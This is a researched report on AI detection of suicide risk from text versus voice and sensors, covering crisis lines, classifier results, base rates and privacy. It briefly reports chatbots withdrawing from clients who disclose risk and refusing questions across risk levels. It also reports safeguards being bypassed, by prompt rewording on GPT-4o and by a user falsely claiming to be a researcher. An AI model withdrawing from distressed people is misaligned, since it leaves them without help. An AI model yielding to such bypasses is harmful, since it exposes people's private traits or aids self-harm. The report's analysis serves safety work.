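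Six systems averaged 35.1% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with 44.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 did worst with 27.9%. The systems identified only 15% of the fearful performances. They rarely labeled a performance fearful, but were right 36 of the 46 times they did.

The benchmark had only one reviewer, so it can't show how often ordinary listeners would agree with the labels, and some of the errors may come from ambiguous performances. The scores are also for systems available in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

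The most common mistake was "neutral", which made up 45% of all answers. The systems gave that label to fearful clips 113 times out of 240 and to sad clips 110 times out of 240. The published counts show how little the label meant:

| Emotion performed | Share of all clips | Share of clips labelled "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14% | 24% |
| Fear or sadness | 29% | 29% |
| Anger or disgust | 29% | 24% |
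| Happiness or surprise | 29% | 22% |

The probability that a clip was fearful or sad, the two emotions closest to distress, was 29% both before and after it was labelled "neutral". The label did make anger, happiness and surprise less likely. It would be right more often in real conversations, but mainly because most speech in them is neutral.

The results are still poor when emotions are sorted into broader categories. Debaupte and colleagues also scored the systems on whether they labeled each clip positive, negative or neutral, leaving out the surprise clips. The best system scored 66.2%, slightly less than the 66.7% a program would have scored by answering "negative" every time, since 160 of the 240 remaining clips were negative.

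For a system meant to detect distress, wrongly labeling someone "neutral" is a worse mistake than most. If the system labels a terrified person "neutral", it asks nothing and nobody learns of the mistake, whereas someone who is fine but labeled angry or sad may get an unnecessary question and can correct it. A product could report very few false alarms and still miss most frightened people.

The label can also do harm when the words are alarming. A chatbot that reads "I can't do this any more" and treats a neutral voice as evidence of calm may respond less seriously than it would have to the text alone. But a flat voice can be a sign of depression. A safer design would let a distressed voice raise concern without letting a neutral one lower it, though this would produce more false alarms. Debaupte and colleagues say that models should not claim to determine a person's inner state or level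 of risk from voice alone.

Some systems were much better than the average on particular emotions. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 70% of the sad clips but only a third of the fearful ones. Hume AI's voice service identified none of the fearful clips but did best on happiness. A developer who cares about distress would learn more from the figures for each emotion than from overall accuracy.

### People whose expression differs from the norm

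A program trained on typical expressions will tend to make more mistakes with people who express themselves differently. The best measurements of this compare cultures. In the webcam study by Cowen and colleagues, expressions of joy, disgust and many other emotions were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe, although the videos produced similar feelings. Programs trained on people in one country predicted feelings less well in another.

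Accuracy improved greatly once the researchers measured each expression against the usual intensity in its own country. The facial movements apparently had much the same meaning across countries and differed mainly in strength. If so, a detector tuned to American faces would underestimate the feelings of many Japanese users. However, the Japanese recordings came from only 61 people, who may not represent the country well.

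*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites evidence that listeners recognise emotion in languages other than their own more often than chance, although perception also differs between languages. This doesn't establish that software can handle unfamiliar accents. Every speaker in *VocalAffectBench* has a General American accent, and its clips have no background noise, so its scores don't measure how well software recognises emotion in other accents or in noisy places.

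Flattened affect, a marked reduction in how much a person's face and voice express, is common in schizophrenia and can occur in depression. Someone with flattened affect may look blank while feeling desperate, and the software's tendency to label expressions "neutral" would make it more likely to miss the desperation. Autistic people may also use facial expression and intonation in ways that other people misread, and a program trained on other people's labels could make the same mistakes.

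The size of these errors is still unknown. The public release of *VocalAffectBench* contains no demographic information, so nobody can use it to compare groups. *AHELM* tested fairness by comparing how well models transcribed male and female speakers, which doesn't measure how well the models read emotion. In one of the most widely used tests in autism research, people match photographs of posed eyes with words for mental states. This measures how well autistic people read others, but evaluating affect recognition requires measuring how well other people or machines read autistic people.

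Even within one group, people differ in how they think an emotion looks on a face. In *Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, 105 people each built the faces they thought looked happy, angry, fearful and sad. The happy faces were similar, but the fearful and sad ones varied a lot from person to person. Each person's choices stayed consistent when tested again, yet 108 other people often misidentified the fearful and sad faces. A single template for sadness or fear is therefore the least likely to suit everyone.

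Comparing users with their own usual expression, as Cowen and colleagues did with countries, might reduce these errors. The system would need many recordings of each person and some knowledge of how they felt at the time. It would also have trouble with someone who was already depressed when they first used it, because their flat voice would become the baseline.

People with alexithymia have trouble putting their feelings into words. A text-only system may miss their distress, so they might benefit more than most people from one that uses a microphone or camera. But researchers usually check emotion labels against people's own reports, which are the least reliable check for this group.

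## How text crisis lines and chatbots judge risk in practice

Crisis counsellors were judging suicide risk from typed messages long before chatbots did. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US crisis line 988 received 2.9 million texts between July 2022 and December 2024. Because counsellors can't see or hear the person texting, they have to ask about things they would otherwise notice.

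### Asking instead of listening

Suppose someone texts a crisis line, "It's fine, it will be over soon." The counsellor can ask whether the person is thinking of suicide. If they say yes, the counsellor next asks whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, and when they intend to act. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a method that many crisis lines use, called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). The helper asks directly about self-harm and plans, persuades the person to accept help, and directs them to it.

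Julie Kroviak, of the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), testified that responders on the department's crisis line must ask about access to lethal means, alcohol and drug use, and who could support the person immediately (Kroviak, 2025). Over text, asking about drinking makes up for not hearing slurred speech, and asking about support makes up for not seeing who else is in the room. Asking about lethal means also gives responders information they would rarely get from hearing the person's voice.

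*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts, as some people fear it will, and may reduce them.

A counsellor can miss a danger if they don't ask about it or the person hides it. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* describes an experiment at a Dutch helpline that used six difficult chats. In one, the person was in a dangerous place and had kept this from the counsellor. The counsellor might have heard traffic or wind over the telephone.

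*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which more than half of telephone crisis calls included no assessment of suicide risk. Text counsellors have the added difficulty of often handling several conversations at once. The German service krisenchat gives its counsellors screening questions and a list of risk factors. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* reports that, in acute cases, they can also call a team that includes doctors and psychotherapists at any hour.

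LaForge and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. They liked being able to reread and edit what they wrote, and to text without being overheard. One hated phone calls and would never have called a crisis line, so staff on a voice line would have learned nothing about that person. Many participants disliked generic replies. One had texted about four times and got much the same advice each time, to seek distraction.

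Anonymity helps people open up, but it also limits what a counsellor can find out. Some of the young adults feared that a counsellor would send the police. At Crisis Text Line, another large US service, fewer than 1% of conversations lead to a response from police or paramedics. Responders interviewed for *Expanding Suicide Crisis Services to Text and Chat* thought that veterans chose typing partly for anonymity. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, reports that many people left one Canadian platform when a form asked for personal information.

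### Outcomes by text and by telephone

The same review found that distress fell during contact with a counsellor by either route. An analysis of 526 Dutch crisis chats found outcomes comparable to those of telephone lines, although the researchers thought counsellors should focus more on suicide during chats. Results were worse on a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to each other, with 35% feeling better afterwards and 12% feeling worse.

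In user surveys, suicidal people rate telephone calls much more highly than online chats. Gould (2025) reports in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* that nearly 98% of suicidal callers thought their call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. In a survey of the same network's online chat, two thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% felt less suicidal by the end. But people chose how to make contact, so those who type may differ from those who call in age, severity or how easily they trust anyone. The questions also differed between the surveys.

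Someone can feel better after a conversation even if the counsellor misjudged the danger. A kind counsellor can comfort them without learning that they have a plan for that night. *Users’ Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* notes warnings against assuming that these short-term gains lead to long-term prevention.

### Two deaths after contact with a crisis line

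In 2021, a veteran died by suicide within an hour of texting the Veterans Crisis Line. The VA's Office of Inspector General investigated and published its findings in *A Patient’s Suicide Following VCL Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023). It found that the responder had not adequately assessed the veteran's preparations for suicide or use of alcohol. It also found that the responder had failed to confirm reduced access to lethal means, involve a relative in the safety plan, or consider moving the conversation to the telephone.

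The responder also did not follow up when the veteran stopped replying, according to Fox News. Silence is hard to interpret in a text conversation because the person may be in danger or asleep, or their phone may have run out of battery. On an open phone line, a responder might hear breathing or movement. A call could have helped here, but so could the questions the responder did not ask or pursue.

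Responders made similar mistakes by telephone in an earlier case. *Veteran Died Hours After 2 Calls to Suicide Hotline Went Unheeded* (2020) quotes a letter from Senator Jon Tester about a veteran who spoke to two responders on the same line. The veteran had reported suicidal thoughts, a past attempt, access to lethal means, and intoxication from alcohol and drugs. Neither responder asked emergency services to check on the veteran.

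In the second call, the veteran denied having current suicidal thoughts or the means to act on them. But VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Veterans Crisis Line Response to a Veteran Caller* (2020) records that the veteran also described telling the first responder about an incident with a gun. The second responder explained that this would be a reason to start a rescue. Two deaths can't show which channel is safer, but in the telephone case the responders heard both the veteran's voice and the alarming words, and still did not send anyone.

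### A program that reads crisis chats

Broadbent and colleagues tested whether a program could find the higher-risk conversations on SafeUT, a crisis-chat app whose counsellors are trained social workers. They used 5,992 conversations from 2020 and 2021. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of these as moderate risk, high risk or in need of an emergency referral, and the rest as low risk. The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the conversations and tested it on 10% it had not seen. They compared the network with a simpler program based on how often words and word pairs occurred.

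| | Neural network | Word-frequency program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 40% |
| Specificity | 93% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The neural network missed 38% of the conversations that counsellors had rated higher risk. Four reviewers read the 32 conversations that one version of it had missed. They found some talk of suicide in 24 (75%), and in 20 (62.5%) the person's initial concern had been resolved by the end, so at least 12 had both.

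Most of the missed conversations, then, included words about suicide. The network may have given more weight to a calm ending, whereas counsellors were told to rate the whole conversation. The two could reasonably give different ratings to someone who arrives suicidal and leaves calmer. The ending matters most in deciding whether to send an ambulance, but the beginning also matters in deciding whether to check on the person the next day.

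The reviewers agreed with the network that 15 of the 32 conversations were lower risk. The counsellors may still have been right, because they could also see a person's earlier use of the app. But eight of the 32 conversations ended with the concern unresolved, so calm endings can't explain every miss.

The network also rated 33 conversations as higher risk when counsellors had not, and 20 of these included talk of suicide. In the paper's table, reviewers rated 13 of the 33 as higher risk, but the paper's text implies about 20, so it is unclear how many real dangers the network caught and the counsellors missed.

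This error review is evidence that a program can fail even when the text contains the relevant words. It can't show how often a text channel hides risk, because the counsellors who supplied the ratings had not heard or seen the person either. If someone typed nothing alarming but would have sounded desperate on the telephone, a low rating would count as correct.

The network also processed the counsellors' messages, so it may have relied partly on their questions, as programs in the depression studies relied on the virtual interviewer's questions.

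### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

Chatbots face a much lower base rate than crisis lines do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The figure for users excludes people who show only implicit signs.

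To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs, had outside experts review them, and looked for the signs in real conversations. The company calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of a condition this rare. Suppose the true share of users were 0.05%, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. The estimate would be about 0.15%, three times the true share. A detector that missed many people could instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates.

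The low base rate also makes it harder to act on a flag. At SafeUT, 60% of the conversations the neural network flagged were higher risk by the counsellors' ratings. If a program with the same sensitivity and specificity screened a population in which 0.15% were at risk, only about 1.3% of the people it flagged would be at risk. A company could accept that error rate for showing a banner with a helpline number, which does little harm to a wrongly flagged user, but not for sending the police.

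OpenAI's figures are based on what people write, so they don't estimate how many users will attempt suicide. They also leave out anyone who feels suicidal but writes about something else.

### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

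That is less agreement than it sounds, because two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI calls the reliability fair. The clinicians were also judging the replies rather than the users' risk, so they could have agreed that someone was in danger but disagreed about whether to offer a breathing exercise or ask about a plan.

The SafeUT review is closer to a test of whether experts can agree on risk from text. Its reviewers disagreed with the counsellors about nearly half of the conversations the network had missed, but these were by definition disputed cases, and the counsellors sometimes had more information. Neither comparison shows whether experts would agree more if they could hear the person.

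This disagreement limits what we can conclude from a test score. On OpenAI's own set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies complied with the company's policy, up from 77% for the previous version. Many clinicians might still have written some of the compliant replies differently.

### Chatbots and the middle of the scale

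HealthDay (2025) summarises a study in which Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handled questions about suicide. Clinicians sorted 30 invented questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk questions, and none of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. The odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high levels did not differ significantly from the odds at the very low level.

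The chatbots acted as if there were only two kinds of question, the most dangerous ones and all the rest. Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly and Gemini was much less likely, so the companies had also made different choices about how cautious to be.

But a direct answer doesn't prove that a chatbot has overlooked the risk, since it could answer and also ask whether the person is safe. The chatbots also had only one question to judge from. As with the question about a lethal dose of medicine, more history or a follow-up question would have helped more than adding levels of refusal. The chatbots in the study are long out of date.

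### When the signs add up

Judd and colleagues examined what happens when the evidence builds up over a conversation. They tested one model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI had released with its training data and code. They wrote scripts for five fictional clients, with seven statements per client. Each statement introduced a new risk factor, such as an earlier suicide attempt, hopelessness or a stressful event.

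Forty-three therapists and trainees put the statements into their own words and sent them to the model. After each reply, they marked whether it named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking. They marked 829 replies in total.

The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the client disclosed more, and it often failed to name the danger. A clinician would normally do the opposite, and someone who has just disclosed a suicide attempt may take the change as rejection. Goel and colleagues saw similar refusals to engage.

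Each new risk factor also made the conversation longer, so the model may have withdrawn because of the length rather than the risk. Only one therapist judged each reply, and other models may behave differently. Still, the clients stated every risk factor in plain words, so the model did not withdraw because it couldn't hear their voices.

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models also found more problems in conversations than in single messages. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, reports the share of appropriate replies in three kinds of test. In the third, the model had to take over a real conversation that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly.

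| Model | Single message with clear risk | Whole conversation | Taking over an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The conversation tests included ambiguous cases, while the first column covers only clear ones, so part of the gap between columns comes from harder cases. The comparison between models is more useful. Opus 4.5 scored 30 points higher than Opus 4.1 on whole conversations, and both received only text, so the improvement came from better use of the same channel. However, Anthropic wrote the tests and decided what counted as appropriate, and these models are now a year old.

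An outside test of Claude in March 2026 found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help. It advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

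### Which failures a microphone would fix

Conversations about suicide go wrong in several ways, and only some of them come from the text channel.

| What goes wrong | An example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A cue never reaches the reader | The Dutch helpline user who hid being in a dangerous place | Background sound, or a question about where they are |
| The system has no history | A user states an intention to die in one chat and starts another | A record of the earlier chat |
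| Signs are spread over a conversation | A harmless-looking request follows an hour of despair | Reading the messages together |
| Nobody asks a follow-up question | One ambiguous question about a medicine | Asking who it is for and whether anyone has taken it |
| The response is wrong although the risk is plain | OLMo-2-32b stops inviting a client to talk | Better training and clearer instructions |

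A microphone would directly address only the missing cue. Hearing distress in someone's voice might also lead a chatbot to ask a follow-up question, but it can ask one without a microphone. A system that withdraws from people who type about a suicide attempt may also withdraw from people who talk about one aloud.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company was also looking for ways to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

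It is harder to tell how much a text-only channel matters when users lie about their state. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by a writer who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by denying that he was and claiming to be a student doing research. Voice is a poor guide to whether people are lying, so hearing him would probably have helped little. His earlier messages might have helped more, if they had described his state.

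Nobody has counted how often each failure occurs in real use. Clinicians could read conversations that preceded a suicide attempt and mark whether the warning signs were already in the text. But if they read only flagged conversations, they would find few failures caused by missing cues, because a person who hides everything is unlikely to be flagged. The published evidence probably makes ignored words seem more common, relative to missing cues, than they are.

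### What companies changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs scattered over time. A model writes these short factual notes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user writes on Monday about wanting to die and on Wednesday asks a seemingly innocent question about medicine, the summary can help ChatGPT connect the two.

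OpenAI reported that safe responses increased by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used conversations designed to be difficult, so the gains don't show how many real users received better help.

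ChatGPT's summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An error could matter more in a summary than in a single reply, because it would carry over into later chats. If a summary recorded a novelist's dark plot as a personal confession, ChatGPT might give the novelist guarded answers for as long as it kept the summary.

Anthropic's classifier already looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations and displayed a banner with helplines. Users can now also complete a safety plan, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that a safety plan lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping, supporters and emergency contacts, and steps to put lethal means out of reach. Writing one also gets the person to state facts about their situation that tone of voice would not reveal.

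Saltz and Leibowicz reported in early 2026 that they knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to a human helper. Some laws now require crisis protocols, but a protocol may do no more than refer the user to a helpline. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that goes further. A user names a friend or relative, who has to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them first. Trained staff then review the situation and decide whether to send the contact a brief notice without details of the chat.

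The staff still judge from text, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The veteran who texted the crisis line in 2021 died within an hour. But a friend who receives the notice can phone or visit, and can then judge from the person's voice, face and room, as well as from years of knowing them.

This feature could have helped someone like Sophie Rottenberg, but only if she had turned it on. People who hide suicidal thoughts for fear of alarming others have a reason to leave it off.

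## What more sensing would catch and what it would expose

A microphone, a camera, typing rhythm, a watch or the phone's location could give an assistant some of the evidence that typed words leave out. Location data might have shown the Dutch helpline counsellor that the person in the chat was somewhere dangerous. But sensors also pick up much that is unrelated to distress, risk or intent, including information about people who never opened the app.

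### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it might add about the user's state | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Agitation, crying, slurred speech | Identity, sex, accent, some illnesses, other people in the room |
| Camera | A fresh injury, an open packet of tablets, a blank face | Identity, approximate age, the home, anyone who walks past |
| Typing rhythm | Unusual slowness or haste | Possible illness, a change of user |
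| Watch or other wearable | Lost sleep, restlessness | Illness, exercise, daily routine |
| Location | A dangerous place, where to send help | Home, workplace, visits to a clinic or place of worship |

*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) cites research that inferred people's health from keystrokes and wearables, and points out that one person's data can reveal things about others. A user who starts typing slowly may be depressed, but may also have a sore wrist or have lent the phone to a child.

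A voice can reveal more than most speakers realise. *Emotionless* (2019) lists stress, smoking, sleep patterns and signs of Parkinson's disease among the things a company might infer from speech. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 audio language models could guess eight traits from 22,064 clips, mostly of public lectures. The nine open models averaged 93% on gender but only 43% on health, 31% on age and 26% on income. Wrong guesses can also harm speakers if an insurer or employer believes them.

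The open models almost never refused to guess a speaker's gender, age or accent. GPT-4o's audio model refused every question about weight and 63% of those about gender. But *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) found that simple prompt changes could get GPT-4o to infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state, although OpenAI prohibited this and had trained the model to refuse. These models are now old, but training a model to refuse doesn't remove the information from the recording.

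Other people's privacy is also at risk. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that an audio model may disclose background speakers, nearby conversations and the location. It also warns that on shared devices, one person's sensitive information may surface in another's session.

### What current products collect

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen continuously, follow pauses and changes in pace, and decide whether to reply or wait. Testers tried to make the models identify speakers and sensitive traits. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, this voice mode doesn't accept video.

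OpenAI collects audio and video that users provide, their approximate location and, if they allow it, their precise location, according to the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026). Users who connect their address books also upload details of people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI states that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. That statement does not rule out every inference, because the policy allows OpenAI to estimate a user's age and to alert linked parents to a serious safety concern. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, reports that under a version effective from September 10, OpenAI may train its models on users' audio and video unless they opt out.

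Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers recordings of audio, video and shared screens from Gemini Live, the assistant's voice mode. On phones, Gemini may also collect call and message logs, contacts and what is on the screen. Gemini can activate by mistake after a noise that resembles "Hey Google", and a recording may include a few seconds from before it activated.

By default, Google doesn't use Live audio and video to improve its services, but it does use the transcripts if the user's activity setting is on. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google also asks users to get permission before recording anyone else, but someone in crisis is unlikely to ask their flatmates.

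Some companies sell software that infers a speaker's state from their voice. Inworld's *Voice AI that hears how people feel* advertises software that returns the speaker's emotion, age, accent, pitch and vocal style with each transcript. In one example, it labels a speaker "stressed" with a confidence of 0.87, and labels the same speaker as in their thirties with a British accent. A developer who wants only the emotion also gets the rest. The program generates the confidence figure, which doesn't establish that 87% of people with that label are stressed.

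Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* offers scores for expression in voice, face and text. By default, the company uses anonymised data from its voice service to improve its models, according to its *Privacy* page. Customers can opt out of this and can also stop the company from storing recordings.

The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) describes a system that would combine a user's sighs, laughter and tone of voice with their location, activity and medication times, and keep a lasting log of their mood. Meta says it may never build what its patents describe. In 2020, Amazon released the Halo Band, a fitness wearable that analysed tone of voice. After a public backlash, Amazon left the microphone out of the next model. It dropped the product line in 2023.

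### A voice test for a million users

Suppose a company ran a voice test on every user. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users write explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent can stand in for the share at risk. Assume the test has 74% sensitivity and 74% specificity, roughly what Mazur and colleagues reported for depression, though suicide risk would probably be harder to detect.

Of a million users, 1,500 would be at risk and the test would flag 1,110 of them. It would also flag 26% of everyone else, or about 259,600 people. About one in 235 flags would be right.

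The test's flags are right much more often for people whose messages have already raised the probability of risk to 20%. Of 1,000 such people, 200 are at risk. The test flags 148 of these and 208 of the other 800, so about 42% of its flags are right. The table gives results for other assumed levels of accuracy.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk users found, of 1,500 | Others flagged, per million users | Correct flags, all users | Correct flags, starting from 20% |
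|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 900 | 399,400 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 74% | 74% | 1,110 | 259,610 | 0.4% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 1,350 | 99,850 | 1.3% | 69% |
| 74% | 99% | 1,110 | 9,985 | 10% | 95% |
| 74% | 99.9% | 1,110 | 999 | 53% | 99% |

Specificity matters most when screening everyone. At 74% specificity, even a test that found all 1,500 people would be right about only 0.6% of the people it flagged.

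The 42% figure is based on the voice test's errors being independent of the text, which is unlikely. Someone who is grieving but safe may write alarming messages and also sound distressed. If half of the 800 people not at risk sounded distressed, instead of 26%, only 27% of the flags would be right.

A company would also have to find the group with a 20% risk first. Suppose a text program finds 900 of the 1,500 people at risk. For 20% of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only 3,600 of the other 998,500 users, which requires a specificity of 99.6%. The program tested on SafeUT's crisis chats had a specificity of 93%. If the company then acted only on people whom the voice test also flagged, it would cut the false alarms from 3,600 to 936, but it would also drop 234 of the 900 people the text program had found.

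The value of the voice result depends on what the company would do with it. At a probability of 20%, a chatbot should already ask whether the person is safe. A distressed voice would raise the probability to 42% and a calm one would lower it to 8%, but asking would still be sensible either way. The result could matter more in deciding whether to alert a trusted contact.

Repeated testing would add false alarms. If the test's errors were independent from one conversation to the next, about 95% of users not at risk would set it off at least once in ten conversations. In practice, errors would tend to recur for the same people, such as those with naturally flat voices. Fewer people would get a false alarm, but some would get them repeatedly.

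### What false alarms and misses cost

An unnecessary police visit can harm a user far more than an unnecessary question, which takes a few seconds to answer. In *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025) studied 10,615 people whom US police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020. In 2,454 cases, reports mentioned signs of mental illness, suicidal behaviour or substance use.

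Police had come to 563 of these encounters because of a suicidal or behavioural crisis, and to another 91 to check on somebody's wellbeing. Most of the 2,454 people had threatened or attacked others, but 245 had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A clinician or other non-police responder was present in 1% of cases. These figures include only encounters that involved a shooting, so they don't show how often a police visit ends safely.

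The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that any police involvement carries risks and that an involuntary intervention can lead to trauma and shame. Its counsellors can't track a caller's exact location, though according to CBS News they can, in rare cases, ask an emergency dispatcher to try. An assistant with access to the phone's location would make it easier to send responders to someone, whether or not that person was in danger.

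The advocacy magazine Mad in America describes a man, called S. in the article, who hadn't known the crisis line could trace his call. His coworkers watched responders take him away. He left the hospital several hours later with a $1,050 ambulance bill and said he could no longer trust the line.

Involuntary hospitalization can also do harm. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people whom emergency physicians in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, evaluated for involuntary admission. Some physicians admitted patients more readily than others, and patients were assigned to physicians in a way that was close to random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of admission on patients about whom physicians would disagree.

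For these borderline patients, admission raised the probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the probability of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Admission also appeared to disrupt people's work and housing. The findings are preliminary and don't apply to patients whom nearly every physician would admit. But if a voice test sent more people for evaluation on weak evidence, some would probably be borderline too.

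People may also become less open after an intervention. In a pilot survey of 62 psychiatric patients, *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* found that after a hospital stay, 36% were less likely to tell their outpatient provider about thoughts of harming themselves, though only 15% said they trusted the provider less. The sample was small, and few of these patients reported coercion.

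Some people hold back before anyone has intervened. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* hesitated to be honest with a university counsellor about suicidal thoughts, partly because they didn't know the state's reporting laws.

When a system misses signs that a user is in danger, the user may die, and the company may never hear about it. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covers a Common Sense Media test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The other 448 prompts weren't necessarily all misses, because some may not have called for an alert. But parents who expect an alert may watch their child less closely, so an unreliable system could leave the child worse off than no system would.

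### Crisis Text Line and BetterHelp

Sensitive records can also reach places users never expected. Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit spinoff that makes customer-service software. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. According to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*, the charity replied that the relationship had always been public and that it shared no personally identifiable information.

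People seeking help from Crisis Text Line received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure, as The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data* reports, and ethics and privacy experts questioned whether someone in crisis could fully consent. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported the charity's efforts to share scrubbed data with academic researchers, but it objected to commercial use of even thoroughly scrubbed data because the conversations were intimate and private.

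Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. A participant in an online discussion titled *Suicide hotline shares data with for profit spinoff* quotes the charity as saying that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, but also writes that Loris would keep the models it had already built. A forum post is weak evidence of what Loris did, but deleting conversations doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them.

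In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the online counselling service BetterHelp. New customers had to fill in a questionnaire that asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. BetterHelp promised to keep their health data private except for limited purposes such as counselling. According to the complaint, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also sent customers' email addresses to Facebook and disclosed that these customers had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to target.

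The FTC's order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. It also required the company to limit how long it kept such data and to tell the recipients to delete the data they had received. Healthcare Dive reports that BetterHelp did not have to admit wrongdoing.

Both cases involved information people had typed, so avoiding microphones doesn't make a service private. Recordings would have been harder to anonymise, though, because a voice can identify the speaker.

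### Ways to limit the exposure

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question first | Voice, face, home and bystanders | The typed answer, which may also be false |
| Turning on voice for one conversation | All other conversations | Everything audible in that one |
| Processing on the device | The recording, from the company and anyone who breaks into its servers | The result, and whatever the phone does with it |
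| Keeping a score and deleting the recording | The sound of the voice | The score, which nobody can then check |
| Altering the voice | Part of the speaker's identity | The words, and often sex, accent and emotional state |

Asking the user first adds the least exposure, and the answer may make a sensor unnecessary. If it doesn't, the chatbot could offer to switch to voice for that conversation. According to DuckDuckGo's *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?*, neither DuckDuckGo nor OpenAI, which supplies the model, stores the audio after the chat ends. DuckDuckGo still warns users that a voice can be a biometric identifier.

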